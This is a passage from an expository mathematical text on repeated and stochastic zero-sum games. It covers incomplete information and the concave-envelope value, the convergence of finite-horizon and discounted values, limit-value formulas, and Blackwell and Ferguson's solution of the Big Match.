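$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}E|p_{t+1}-p_t|\le\sqrt{T\,p(1-p)}.$$

For example, over 10,000 stages from p = 1/2, the belief moves by at most 50 in total on average, or 0.005 per stage.

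The informed player also cannot use its information without moving the belief. At a belief q, let $x^a(i)$ and $x^b(i)$ be the probabilities that the two types choose row i. The expected movement of the belief is

$$q(1-q)\sum_i|x^a(i)-x^b(i)|.$$

If both types used the average row probabilities, $qx^a+(1-q)x^b$, the stage payoff would be at most u(q). With payoffs bounded by M, using each type's actual probabilities instead adds at most 2M times the expected change in the belief.

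Finally, u is never above cav u, and the average of the beliefs is the prior. By Jensen's inequality, the expected value of $u(p_t)$ is therefore at most cav u(p). Adding up the stages gives

$$\operatorname{cav}u(p)\;\le\;v_T(p)\;\le\;\operatorname{cav}u(p)+\frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt T}.$$

In the corner game at p = 1/2, this means $v_T$ is at most 0.35 for T = 100 and at most 0.26 for T = 10,000. Renault also notes that $v_T$ never increases with T.

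No general bound can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt T$, because Zamir found games whose error is of that order. Sandomirskiy (2012), in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States*, also reports Mertens and Zamir's exact result for the largest possible movement. From p = 1/2, this maximum is close to $0.40\sqrt T$ for large T, slightly less than the $0.5\sqrt T$ in the proof. The constant 0.40 is the height of the standard normal density at zero, rounded.

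### One strategy for the uninformed player

The split works at every horizon, so the informed player can guarantee cav u without knowing T. The uninformed player's reply in the proof depends on knowing the informed player's strategy, which makes it less reliable. Suppose the uninformed player in the three-column game expects the best split, so chooses the middle column after Top and the left column after Bottom. An informed player who always plays Bottom for type a and Top for type b then earns 4 at every stage instead of 1.

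A safer strategy for the uninformed player is to play an optimal m-stage strategy in repeated blocks, forgetting the history after each one. This keeps the average payoff in each block at or below $v_m(p)$, even if the informed player remembers earlier blocks. An unfinished last block has a negligible effect when the horizon T is much larger than m. Since $v_m(p)$ is close to cav u(p) for large m, the uninformed player can hold the average close to cav u(p) at every sufficiently long horizon. This proves that cav u(p) is the uniform value.

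Kohlberg showed in 1975 that the uninformed player can also use a strategy based on past payoffs, which works as follows.

1. Draw a tangent line to cav u at the prior. Its heights at p = 1 and p = 0 are the most that the uninformed player should pay on average to type a and to type b.
2. After each stage, calculate the average payoff that the past actions would have given under each matrix, and how far each average exceeds its target.
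3. Treat the shares of the two types in the total excess as a belief, and use the best mix of columns for the corresponding average matrix. If there is no excess, any column will do.

In the corner game at p = 1/2, both targets are 1/4. The uninformed player chooses Left with a probability equal to type b's share of the excess over these targets. If only type a's payoff is above its target, the uninformed player chooses Right, where type a earns nothing. Blackwell's theory of approachability shows that the expected excess is at most of order $1/\sqrt T$, whatever the informed player does. Tossing a fair coin at every stage would be much worse for the uninformed player, since the informed player could then earn an expected 1/2 at every stage.

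Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) write in *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* that Aumann and Maschler saw such strategies as rules of thumb, useful even when the players know the game's length but find it too cumbersome to take into account.

### When both players have private information

Aumann and Maschler also studied games in which each player knows only its own type and player 1 maximises. Let p be the probability that player 1 has type a, and q the probability that player 2 has type b, with the types drawn independently. If both players ignore their types, they play the average matrix, whose value is u(p, q). Let $\operatorname{cav}_1$ denote the concave envelope in p, and $\operatorname{vex}_2$ the convex envelope in q, which is the largest convex function nowhere above the original.

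The most that player 1 can guarantee at every long horizon is $\operatorname{cav}_1\operatorname{vex}_2u$, and the least that player 2 can guarantee to pay is $\operatorname{vex}_2\operatorname{cav}_1u$. A uniform value exists only if these are equal. Renault gives an example by Mertens and Zamir in which they differ. Player 1's other type is a′, player 2's is b′, and the matrices are

$$G^{ab}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\-1&1&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad G^{ab'}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&1&-1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

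$$G^{a'b}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1&-1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^{a'b'}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging them gives

$$u(p,q)=-\min\{|p-q|,\;|p+q-1|\}.$$

The game starts at p = q = 1/2, where u = 0. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 can reveal its own type completely and bring the payoff down to −1/2. Player 1 does better by splitting p between 1/4 and 3/4, after which player 2 can bring the payoff down only to −1/4, the most player 1 can guarantee. But if player 2 first reveals information that moves q to any value, player 1 can split p between q and 1 − q, where u = 0, so player 2 can guarantee only 0. Each player would rather reveal its information after the other, and because the two guarantees differ, there is no uniform value.

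The T-stage values still converge. Mertens and Zamir proved in 1971 that $v_T$ converges to the only continuous function f that satisfies both

$$f=\operatorname{vex}_2\max(u,f)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f=\operatorname{cav}_1\min(u,f).$$

Where f is above u, the second equation can hold only if player 1 splits the probability of its type, and where f is below u, the first can hold only if player 2 splits the probability of its own type. The error is again of order $1/\sqrt T$. In the example, the limit is between −1/4 and 0.

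In these games, the limit of $v_T$ always exists, but the uniform value may not. Castellon Koltun and colleagues use "asymptotic value" for the limit of $v_T$, and mistakenly credit Mertens and Zamir with proving that it need not exist. Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, credit Aumann and Maschler with showing that the uniform value can fail to exist, and Mertens and Zamir with showing that $v_T$ converges. They also note that the limit can be hard to compute, and that polynomial equations and inequalities are not always enough to describe it.

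The convergence result extends to correlated types, but the formula for $v_{T+1}$ in terms of $v_T$ no longer gives either player a strategy. Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton (2014), in *Optimal strategies in repeated games with incomplete information*, explain that the new beliefs depend on both players' strategies, so neither player can calculate them alone. When only one player is informed, that player controls the beliefs and can use the formula, as in the two-stage calculation above.

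Gensbittel and Oliu-Barton construct optimal strategies from the dual game, a modified game in which player 1 chooses its own type and a deduction set for that type is subtracted from its payoff. With suitable deductions, a good strategy for player 2 in the dual game is also good in the original. When only player 1 has private information, the heights of a tangent to the value can serve as the deductions, much like the payoff targets in Kohlberg's strategy.

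### Types that change during play

If the type changes over time, information the informed player reveals can go out of date. In the corner game, suppose chance redraws the type at every stage with equal probabilities, and the informed player sees each draw. It can then play Top for type a and Bottom for type b at every stage. Each action reveals only the current type, which doesn't help predict the next one, so the informed player earns 1/2 per stage. With a fixed type, the limit value is only 1/4.

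More generally, the type can follow a Markov chain that the players' actions do not affect. Renault proved in 2006 that a uniform value exists when only one player observes the chain. Gensbittel and Renault proved that $v_T$ converges when the players observe separate, independent chains. If actions can affect a hidden state, $v_T$ may fail to converge.

In Gensbittel and Renault's theory, a player who reveals nothing may still use some of its information. In their example, the type either switches between a and b with probability 1/3 at each stage or stays at c forever. Evidence about whether the current type is a or b loses two-thirds of its effect on the belief at each stage, while evidence that the type is c keeps its full effect. The informed player therefore needs to conceal only whether the type is c, and can use its knowledge of whether the current type is a or b.

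If every type can eventually change into every other, the prior does not affect the limit value. When the chains do not cycle, a player can ignore its information until the old beliefs no longer matter, play an optimal strategy for a much longer block, and repeat, so that waiting takes up a negligible share of the stages. Gensbittel and Renault show that this gives a uniform value even when both players have private information.

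If the type is fixed, the informed player can reveal everything it wants to at the start, but if the type changes over time, it may have to keep revealing information. *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) studies this problem with two types, discounted payoffs and very short stages. While the informed player reveals nothing, the uninformed player's belief drifts towards the chain's stationary distribution. The informed player may want to keep the belief out of an interval where u is low. When the belief drifts down to the upper end of such an interval, the informed player reveals just enough to hold the belief there until it jumps, at a random time, to the lower end.

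Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also analyse the corner game when type a can turn into b but never back. The informed player still reveals nothing, and the uninformed player's belief that the type is a falls to 0. If the rate of change equals the discount rate, the value is p/2 − p²/3, or 1/6 at p = 1/2. For a very patient player, the value is close to 0 because the type is b for almost the whole game.

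*Markov games with frequent actions and incomplete information* extends the splitting lemma to these games.

In that 2013 paper, the informed player can produce any random sequence of beliefs in which the expected next belief equals the current one, adjusted for the chance that the type changes.

### Very large sets of types

The $1/\sqrt T$ bound also holds for any finite number of types, with $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ replaced by the sum of $\sqrt{p_k(1-p_k)}$ over all types k. With infinitely many types, this sum can be infinite. Sandomirskiy shows that the error still shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt T$ if

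$$\sum_k p_k\sqrt{\ln(1/p_k)}$$

is finite. This covers most familiar priors, but not those that put a lot of weight on very unlikely types.

For such priors, convergence can be much slower. If $p_k$ is proportional to $1/(k(\ln k)^{5/4})$ for k = 2, 3, …, Sandomirskiy's formula allows an error that shrinks roughly like $T^{-1/4}$. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about 10,000 times as many stages, instead of 100 times. Still, $v_T$ converges to cav u for every prior on a countable set of types.

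With a continuous prior, the error may not vanish. Sandomirskiy constructs a game in which $v_T$ stays at least 1/2 above cav u in the limit. The example is extreme because its payoffs are discontinuous in the type at every point. The slow convergence with countably many types also needs infinitely many actions. If the players have m and n actions, Neyman shows that the error stays below $4M\sqrt{2mn\ln2}/\sqrt T$, which is about $9.4M/\sqrt T$ for two actions each.

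### Payoffs other than the long-run average

Castellon Koltun and colleagues ask how much of the theorem still holds when the payoff is some other function of the whole play. They require only that changing finitely many actions never affects the payoff. The long-run average has this property, as does a payoff that depends on whether the long-run frequency of successes exceeds some threshold, but the discounted payoff does not.

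For all such payoffs, the most that the informed player can guarantee is still cav u, where u is now the value of the infinite game in which neither player knows the type. The informed player can guarantee this by releasing information once, at the start. Delaying would not help, because the uninformed player could wait until the informed player had revealed everything, and the stages before that would not affect the payoff.

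The uninformed player, however, may be unable to hold the payoff down to cav u. In a game that Castellon Koltun and colleagues adapt from Laraki, the players take turns to choose L or R, and the informed player receives the following payoffs:

| | Type a | Type b |
|---|---|---|
| The uninformed player chooses L infinitely often | −1 | 2 |
| Only the informed player chooses L infinitely often | −2 | 1 |
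| Neither does | 0 | 0 |

At p = 1/2, cav u = 1/4. The informed player can guarantee this by moving the uninformed player's belief in type a to 0 with probability 1/4 and to 2/3 with probability 3/4, since u(0) = 1 and u(2/3) = 0.

But the uninformed player cannot guarantee that the informed player's average payoff stays below 1/2. Given the uninformed player's strategy, the informed player can choose R for a long time and predict, with arbitrarily small error, whether the uninformed player would keep returning to L. If so, the informed player continues with R and gets −1 or 2 depending on its type, an average of 1/2. If not, it chooses R forever for type a and L forever for type b, which gives 0 for type a and at least 1 for type b, an average of at least 1/2.

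When the payoff is the long-run average, Kohlberg's strategy protects the uninformed player by responding to past stage payoffs. This game has no stage payoffs, so that strategy can't be used here. If the uninformed player knows the informed player's strategy, it can still hold the payoff close to 1/4 by following its beliefs, but no single strategy does this against every strategy of the informed player.

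The gap remains if we replace "infinitely often" with "in more than 10% of that player's turns", measured by the upper limit of the frequency. The game still has no value, even though changing a negligible share of the actions then has no effect on the payoff.

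## A finite zero-sum game: why the optimal averages converge

Suppose now that both players see the current state and their actions can change it. If such a game is zero-sum and has finitely many states and actions, the values $v_T$ and $v_\lambda$ converge to the same number. Bewley and Kohlberg proved this in 1976 in *The Asymptotic Theory of Stochastic Games*. The best strategies can change with $T$, so this result does not follow from convergence under fixed strategies.

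A small game illustrates the proof. The row player wants a high payoff and the column player a low one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, and play continues | 1 forever |
| Bottom | 1 forever | 0 forever |

"1 forever" means that the row player receives 1 at this stage and at every later stage.

### Shapley's equations

Shapley's method replaces the rest of the game with its value. When T stages remain, each pair of actions leads to a stage payoff and then to a game with T − 1 stages. The players therefore face a one-shot matrix game, and

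$$T\,v_T(s)=\operatorname{val}_{i,j}\Big[g(s,i,j)+\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,i,j)\,(T-1)\,v_{T-1}(s')\Big],$$

where val is the value of the matrix with rows i and columns j. The row player can guarantee the right-hand side by playing optimally in this matrix and then optimally in the shorter game. The column player can hold the total down to the same amount in the same way. The best mix depends only on the state and the number of stages left, so both players have optimal Markov strategies.

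The discounted game has a similar equation, with the same unknown on both sides:

$$v_\lambda(s)=\operatorname{val}_{i,j}\Big[\lambda g(s,i,j)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{s'}q(s'\mid s,i,j)\,v_\lambda(s')\Big].$$

If two guesses for $v_\lambda$ differ by at most d in every state, the resulting right-hand sides differ by at most (1 − λ)d. The equation therefore has exactly one solution. Since the remaining game depends only on the current state, both players have optimal stationary strategies.

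In the small game, let V be the total value of the remaining T − 1 stages, $(T-1)v_{T-1}$. The matrix is then

$$\begin{pmatrix}V&T\\T&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the row player chooses Top with probability p, it expects pV + (1 − p)T against Left and pT against Right. The two are equal at p = T/(2T − V), and the total value is then pT. Dividing by T gives

$$v_T=\frac{1}{2-\frac{T-1}{T}\,v_{T-1}},\qquad v_1=\frac12.$$

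The next three values are 4/7, 21/34 and 136/209. The row player optimally chooses Top with probability $v_T$, and by symmetry the column player chooses Left with the same probability.

For the discounted game, the same calculation gives v = 1/(2 − (1 − λ)v), or

$$(1-\lambda)v^2-2v+1=0.$$

For λ below 1, the roots are 1/(1 + √λ) and 1/(1 − √λ). The second is above 1, the highest possible payoff, so $v_\lambda=1/(1+\sqrt\lambda)$. At λ = 1, only the first stage counts and the value is 1/2, which agrees with the formula.

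| T | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v_T$ | 0.5 | 0.571 | 0.618 | 0.651 | 0.749 | 0.907 | 0.990 |
| $v_\lambda$ at λ = 1/T | 0.5 | 0.586 | 0.634 | 0.667 | 0.760 | 0.909 | 0.990 |

Both values tend to 1. For large T, $v_T$ is about $1-1/\sqrt T$.

### Where the square root comes from

Suppose the row player chooses Bottom with a small probability ε at every stage. If the column player always chooses Right, the game ends at once, and the row player gets 0 forever with probability ε and 1 forever otherwise. This lowers the row player's expected payoff by ε. If the column player always chooses Left, the game ends with a payoff of 1 forever as soon as the row player chooses Bottom, which takes about 1/ε stages. This wait lowers the discounted payoff by about λ/ε.

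A smaller ε reduces the first loss and increases the second. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at ε ≈ √λ. At λ = 0.0001, the row player should choose Bottom about once in a hundred stages, and loses about 0.01 compared with the limit value of 1.

With any fixed small ε, the row player secures almost 1 − ε at every sufficiently long horizon, so the uniform value of this game is also 1. But as λ goes to 0, the optimal strategies approach "always Top", which earns nothing against a column player who always chooses Left.

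### Bewley and Kohlberg's proof for discounted values

The proof starts by describing the values and optimal strategies with polynomial inequalities. Let x be the probability of Top, y the probability of Left and w the value of the small game. Then x is optimal if it earns at least w against each column, and y is optimal if it concedes at most w to each row:

$$x(1-\lambda)w+1-x\ge w,\qquad x\ge w,$$
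$$y(1-\lambda)w+1-y\le w,\qquad y\le w,$$

with x and y between 0 and 1. A larger game has more inequalities of this kind, a few for each state and action, but always finitely many.

Next, we eliminate the strategies. In the first line, a larger x makes the left inequality harder to satisfy, so the best choice is the smallest allowed value, x = w. Some x therefore works exactly when (1 − λ)w² − 2w + 1 ≥ 0. In the second line, the best choice is y = w, and some y works exactly when the same expression is at most 0. Together, these two conditions give the quadratic equation found above.

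By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, we can always eliminate some of the variables from finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities and be left with finitely many polynomial conditions on the others. Hence finitely many polynomial conditions on λ and $v_\lambda$ alone describe how the value depends on the discount rate.

This rules out endless oscillation. For any number c, finitely many polynomial conditions on λ determine where $v_\lambda$ is above c. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so these values of λ form finitely many intervals and isolated points. For all sufficiently small λ, then, $v_\lambda$ is always above c, always below c, or always equal to c. Since this is true of every c, $v_\lambda$ has a limit as λ goes to 0. By contrast, the discounted payoff of the doubling runs crosses 1/2 infinitely often as λ goes to 0, so no finite list of polynomial conditions can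 describe it.

The polynomial conditions also give a formula. For some whole number M and all small λ,

$$v_\lambda(s)=\sum_{m=0}^{\infty}r_m(s)\,\lambda^{m/M}.$$

In the small game, M = 2 and the series is 1 − λ^{1/2} + λ − λ^{3/2} + …. With a single player, the value is a ratio of polynomials in λ by Blackwell's theorem, so its series contains only whole powers of λ. Bewley and Kohlberg found a similar series for optimal strategies.

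The series implies that the slope of $v_\lambda$ is at most a constant times $\lambda^{1/M-1}$ near 0. This bound can go to infinity as λ goes to 0, but the area under it is finite. The value therefore has bounded total variation, meaning that its rises and falls as λ goes to 0 add up to a finite amount. In the small game, the value only rises, from 1/2 at λ = 1 towards 1, so its total variation is 1/2.

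### From discounting to a fixed number of stages

It remains to show that $v_T$ has the same limit. Renault gives a short argument, which he credits to Neyman, that compares $v_T$ with the discounted value at λ = 1/T.

In both games the first stage has weight 1/T and everything after it has weight (T − 1)/T. The two values can therefore differ only because the players value the future differently, at $v_{T-1}$ in one game and $v_{1/T}$ in the other. Let $e_T$ be the largest gap between $v_T$ and $v_{1/T}$ over all starting states, and let $\delta_T$ be the largest change in the discounted value between λ = 1/(T − 1) and λ = 1/T. Then

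$$e_T\le\frac{T-1}{T}\,(e_{T-1}+\delta_T).$$

The gap is zero at T = 1. Multiplying by T and adding up these inequalities gives

$$e_T\le\frac1T\sum_{n=2}^{T}(n-1)\,\delta_n .$$

Because the total variation is bounded, the sum of all the $\delta_n$ is finite. The early terms on the right, once divided by $T$, tend to 0 as $T$ grows. In the late terms, each $\delta_n$ has a weight below 1, and the sum of these $\delta_n$ is as small as we like if we start late enough. So $e_T$ tends to 0, and $v_T$ converges to the limit of $v_\lambda$.

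The slope bound also implies that the gap is at most of order $T^{-1/M}$ if M is at least 2, and at most of order (ln T)/T if M = 1. In the small game the gap is much smaller, about 1/(4T) for large T.

### What the proof needs

We use finiteness when we write down the inequalities and eliminate the strategies. With infinitely many actions, the list of inequalities can be infinite, and then the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem does not apply. *A zero-sum stochastic game with compact action sets and no asymptotic value* (Vigeral, 2013) gives an example with only four states in which neither $v_T$ nor $v_\lambda$ converges. The comparison of $v_T$ with $v_{1/T}$ does not require finiteness, as long as Shapley's equations hold and the discounted values have bounded total variation.

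The players must also see the state, so that Shapley's equations have one unknown value for each state. If the state were hidden, the equations would have one unknown for each possible belief about the state, of which there are infinitely many.

The players do not need to see each other's past actions, because their optimal strategies depend only on the state and, in the T-stage game, the stage number. By contrast, Attia and Oliu-Barton point out that the existence of the uniform value relies on players observing their past payoffs.

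### A total that grows like a logarithm

Bewley and Kohlberg also found a game in which $v_T$ behaves like (ln T)/T. The following game has this property:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |
| Bottom | 1, and play continues | −1 forever |

Let $V_T=T\,v_T$ be the total value. Shapley's equation uses the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}V_{T-1}&V_{T-1}+1\\V_{T-1}+1&-T\end{pmatrix},$$

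and its value gives

$$V_T=V_{T-1}+\frac{1}{T+2+V_{T-1}},\qquad V_0=0.$$

Each extra stage therefore adds about 1/T to the total, which grows like ln T. The total is about 1.5 for ten stages, 3.4 for a hundred and 8.0 for ten thousand. The average tends to 0, but more slowly than 1/T.

With T stages left, the row player chooses Bottom with probability about 1/T. A higher probability would risk too many stages at −1, and a lower one would earn less against Left. As the end approaches, fewer stages are at risk, so the row player can choose Bottom more often and earn more per stage.

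A player with a constant discount rate never gets closer to the end. The discounted value satisfies

$$v_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda+(1-\lambda)v_\lambda},$$

so it is close to λ when λ is small. At λ = 0.01 it is 0.0097, compared with 0.034 for a hundred stages. The two values have the same limit, but their ratio grows without bound.

The power series for $v_\lambda$ therefore has no exact counterpart for $v_T$, since no series in a fractional power of T produces ln T. Bewley and Kohlberg showed in *The Asymptotic Solution of a Recursion Equation Occurring in Stochastic Games*, also from 1976, that such a series can approximate the total value $V_T$ of any finite game with an error of order ln T.

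### When the two limits agree in general

Hardy and Littlewood's theorem links the two limits for a single stream of payoffs, but it does not establish the same link for values, because the players may use a different strategy for each T and each λ.

In 1992, Lehrer and Sorin proved a version for one-player problems that allows infinitely many states. It says that $v_T$ converges uniformly over all starting states if and only if $v_\lambda$ does, and in that case the limits are equal. Uniform convergence means that, for any margin of error, a single horizon is long enough for every starting state. With finitely many states, convergence at each state implies uniform convergence.

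Ziliotto's *A Tauberian theorem for nonexpansive operators and applications to zero-sum stochastic games* (2015) extends the theorem to two-player zero-sum games. Action sets may also be infinite, provided that payoffs are bounded and the values exist and satisfy Shapley's equations. The theorem no longer requires bounded total variation.

To see why uniform convergence of $v_T$ is enough, take λ = 1/T and consider the first εT stages. The two games give these stages almost the same weights, with a total mismatch of order ε². The later stages carry a weight of about 1 − ε, and play may begin them in any state. If $v_T$ has nearly converged from every state, the T-stage game values those later stages at nearly $v_T$ of the new state. The largest gap e between the two values then satisfies, for some constant C,

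$$e\le(1-\varepsilon)e+C\varepsilon^2,$$

so e is at most Cε. For the reverse direction, Ziliotto chains together many such blocks, each with a slightly shorter horizon than the one before.

Convergence from each starting state separately is not enough. Suppose a player climbs an endless ladder, earning 0 at each stage, and may step off at any time. After k stages of climbing, stepping off earns 1 for the next k stages and 0 from then on. With T stages in total, the best plan is to climb for half of them, so $v_T$ tends to 1/2. In the discounted problem, stepping off after k stages is worth

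$$(1-\lambda)^k-(1-\lambda)^{2k}.$$

This has the form x − x², which is at most 1/4, and $v_\lambda$ tends to 1/4. A known end date lets the player place all the 1s just before the end, but a discounted game has no such date. The convergence of $v_T$ is not uniform because, for every T, there are rungs at T or higher, and a player who starts on one of them can step off at once and average 1 over T stages.

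Ziliotto shows that the two limits can also differ in a game with finitely many hidden states, even when both players know the starting state. The minimising player first chooses between a constant payoff x above 1/2 and a second game. The second game's discounted value tends to 1/2, but its T-stage value stays above x for long horizons, so the limit of $v_\lambda$ for the whole game is 1/2 and the limit of $v_T$ is x.

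Gensbittel and Renault had asked whether $v_\lambda$ converges, as $v_T$ does, when each player privately observes its own independent Markov chain. Ziliotto's theorem also shows that it converges to the same limit.

In finite games with observed states, the limit value is robust to other changes. Attia and Oliu-Barton describe a result of Neyman and Sorin about games of random length, in which the players receive signals about how many stages remain. As the expected length grows, the value tends to the same limit, provided that the expected number of remaining stages falls during play.

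Attia and Oliu-Barton also report that, when both players use optimal strategies at a small λ, the expected payoff averages close to the limit value over any block of stages with a length of order 1/λ. In the square-root game with λ = 0.0001, play ends after about 51 stages on average, and ends at 1 with probability 99.5%. The row player therefore receives about 1 per stage for almost all of the first 10,000 stages.

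### Simpler proofs and a formula

*The asymptotic value in finite stochastic games* (Oliu-Barton, 2012) proves without the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem that $v_\lambda$ converges. The proof uses strategies that choose each action with probability close to $c\lambda^e$, for constants c and e. In the square-root game, for example, Bottom has c = 1 and e = 1/2.

For stationary strategies, the discounted payoff is a ratio of two finite sums, where each term is a product of powers of λ and of choice probabilities. Oliu-Barton takes a sequence of discount rates along which $v_\lambda$ approaches its upper limit, then a subsequence along which the relative sizes of these terms converge. Some strategy with choice probabilities of the form $c\lambda^e$ gives the same relative sizes for all small λ. This strategy therefore guarantees almost the upper limit for every small λ, so the lower and upper limits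 of $v_\lambda$ are equal.

Attia and Oliu-Barton go further and give a formula for the limit. A natural first attempt would be to list all the pure stationary strategies, calculate the discounted payoff for each pair, and take the value of the resulting matrix. In the square-root game this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

whose value is 1/2 for every λ. The answer is wrong because the matrix describes players who randomise once and then repeat the same action forever, while the optimal strategies randomise afresh at every stage.

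Renault (2021) explains in *Limit value in stochastic games* how the formula avoids this problem. Under stationary strategies, the discounted payoff γ is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are each linear in the probabilities a player uses in any one state, but the fraction is not. Attia and Oliu-Barton therefore subtract a candidate value z from each payoff and multiply by the denominator D, which gives a matrix with entries D(γ − z). The discounted value is the only z for which this matrix has value 0.

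In the square-root game, leaving out a common factor of λ², the new matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-\lambda z&1-z\\1-z&-z\end{pmatrix}.$$

For z between 0 and 1, its value is

$$\frac{(1-z)^2-\lambda z^2}{2-z+\lambda z},$$

which is 0 exactly when z = 1/(1 + √λ).

In any finite game, the value of the new matrix is positive if z is below $v_\lambda$ and negative if z is above it. For each fixed z, this value is a single ratio of polynomials in λ once λ is small enough, so its sign stops changing as λ goes to 0. So for each z, $v_\lambda$ eventually stays above z, stays below z, or equals z. This gives another elementary proof that $v_\lambda$ converges.

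To find the limit value, Attia and Oliu-Barton divide the value of the full matrix by $\lambda^n$, where n is the number of states, and let λ go to 0. The limit value is the number at which the result changes from positive to negative as z increases. In the square-root game, it is 1.

A computer can find this number by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it and using linear programming to check the sign at the midpoint. Ten halvings shrink the interval about a thousandfold. The difficulty is the size of the matrix, which has one row for every pure stationary strategy. With two actions in each of 20 states, it has more than a million rows.

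### Which numbers can be limit values

A matrix game with rational entries always has a rational value. The limit value of a stochastic game with rational payoffs and probabilities may be irrational, but it is always algebraic, meaning that it is a root of a nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients. The number π is not algebraic, so it cannot be the limit value of such a game. The degree of an algebraic number is the lowest degree of such a polynomial. For example, √2 has degree 2.

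In *Values of Absorbing Recursive Games Express All Real Algebraic Numbers*, Asadi and Chatterjee (2026) show that if a game has a single non-absorbing state, m actions for each player and rational data, the possible limit values are exactly the real algebraic numbers of degree at most m. Oliu-Barton had proved in 2021 that no higher degree can occur. In 2023, Oliu-Barton and Vigeral conjectured that every real algebraic number of degree m does occur, and Asadi and Chatterjee proved it.

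One of their examples, from Oliu-Barton and Vigeral, has the limit value √2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, then 2 forever with probability 1/2; otherwise play continues | 1 forever |
| Bottom | 1 forever | 2 forever |

Every pair of actions has a positive chance of ending this game, which makes the formula simpler. For each pair, take the final payoff minus z, and multiply it by the probability that the game ends. The limit value is the z for which the resulting matrix has value 0. Here the matrix is

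$$\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12(2-z)&1-z\\1-z&2-z\end{pmatrix}.$$

At z = √2, a row player who chooses Top with probability √2/(1 + √2), or about 0.586, gets 0 against either column. A column player who chooses Left with the same probability concedes 0 against either row.

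## The Big Match: one strategy for every long horizon

Gillette's Big Match is the standard example of how much a good strategy can depend on knowing the horizon T. As before, the row player wants a high payoff.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 forever | 0 forever |
| Bottom | 0, and play continues | 1, and play continues |

Hansen and colleagues describe the Big Match as a guessing game. At each stage, the row player predicts the column player's action, choosing Top to predict Left or Bottom to predict Right, and earns 1 if the prediction is correct. Once the row player predicts Left, the result of that prediction repeats at every later stage.

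### The same value at every horizon

The column player can toss a fair coin at every stage. Bottom then yields 0 or 1 with equal probability, and Top leads to 0 forever or 1 forever with equal probability. The expected payoff is therefore 1/2 at every stage, whatever the row player does.

The row player can also secure 1/2 if it knows T. Before play, it randomly picks the stage at which it will first play Top, or decides never to play it, with each of these T + 1 options equally likely.

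If the column player plays Right at stage s, the row player's total rises by 1 under the T − s + 1 options in which Top comes later or never. If the column player plays Left at stage s, only the option with Top at exactly that stage benefits, and it earns 1 at each of the T − s + 1 stages from s to T. Either way, stage s contributes (T − s + 1)/(T + 1) to the expected total. These contributions add up to T/2, so the expected average is exactly 1/2 against every sequence of Lefts and Rights.

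In the discounted game, the row player secures 1/2 by playing Top with probability λ/(1 + λ) at every stage. So $v_T=v_\lambda=1/2$ for every T and λ, and the values converge trivially.

The row player can still do badly if it prepares for the wrong horizon. Suppose it prepares for 100 stages and the game lasts 10,000. If the column player plays Right for the first 100 stages, the payoff becomes permanently 0 with probability 100/101, and the row player averages less than 0.015. If the row player prepares for 10,000 stages and the game lasts only 100, the column player can play Left throughout and hold the average to about 0.005.

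### Strategies that ignore the past

The players have a choice in only one state, so a Markov strategy for the row player is a list $x_1,x_2,\dots$, where $x_t$ is the probability of playing Top at stage $t$ if the game is still going. No such list guarantees a positive amount at every long horizon. The column player's reply depends on whether the probabilities have a finite sum.

If the sum is infinite, the column player plays Right forever. The row player then earns 1 at stage t only if it has not yet played Top, which has probability

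$$(1-x_1)(1-x_2)\cdots(1-x_t)\le e^{-(x_1+\dots+x_t)}.$$

This tends to 0, and so does the average. Every stationary strategy that ever plays Top belongs to this case.

If the sum is finite, then for any δ > 0 there is a stage N after which the remaining probabilities add up to less than δ. The column player plays Right through stage N and Left from then on. After stage N the row player can earn anything only by playing Top, and the probability that it ever does so is below δ. Hence

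$$U_T\le\frac NT+\delta,$$

which is below 2δ once T exceeds N/δ. For example, if $x_t=1/(t+1)^2$ and the column player switches to Left after stage 100, the row player averages less than 0.02 over 10,000 stages.

A finite memory does not help the row player if the column player can see its current setting. Suppose the probability of Top depends only on that setting, and let x be its smallest positive value. The column player plays Left in the settings where the row player never plays Top, and Right in all the others. The row player earns nothing in the stages where the column player plays Left. Each stage where the column player plays Right ends the game at 0 with probability at least x, so on average there are at most 1/x such stages. The row player's expected total therefore never exceeds 1/x, however long the game lasts.

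Hansen and colleagues prove that public finite memory remains worthless even if the row player can also use the stage number. But the row player can come close to 1/2 if it uses the stage number and keeps its finite memory hidden. In the discounted game, according to *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025), no Markov strategy and no finite automaton is near-optimal for the row player at every small λ.

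### A strategy that keeps count

Blackwell and Ferguson solved the Big Match in 1968, with strategies that respond to the column player's past actions. In the version that Renault presents, the row player fixes a whole number M and keeps a count m of past Rights minus past Lefts. While the game continues, it plays Top with probability

$$\frac{1}{(m+M+1)^2}.$$

After many Rights, the row player has earned a lot and can wait, so it rarely risks Top. After many Lefts, it has earned little and plays Top more often, though each Left also exposed the column player to the risk that Top would end the game with a payoff of 1. If m falls to −M, the row player plays Top for certain.

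When M = 9 and the column player always plays Right, the row player's probabilities of playing Top are 1/100, 1/121, 1/144 and so on. These shrink so fast that, with probability 0.9, the row player never plays Top, so its expected long-run average payoff is 0.9. If the column player always plays Left instead, the row player plays Top by stage 10 and earns 1 at every stage from then on.

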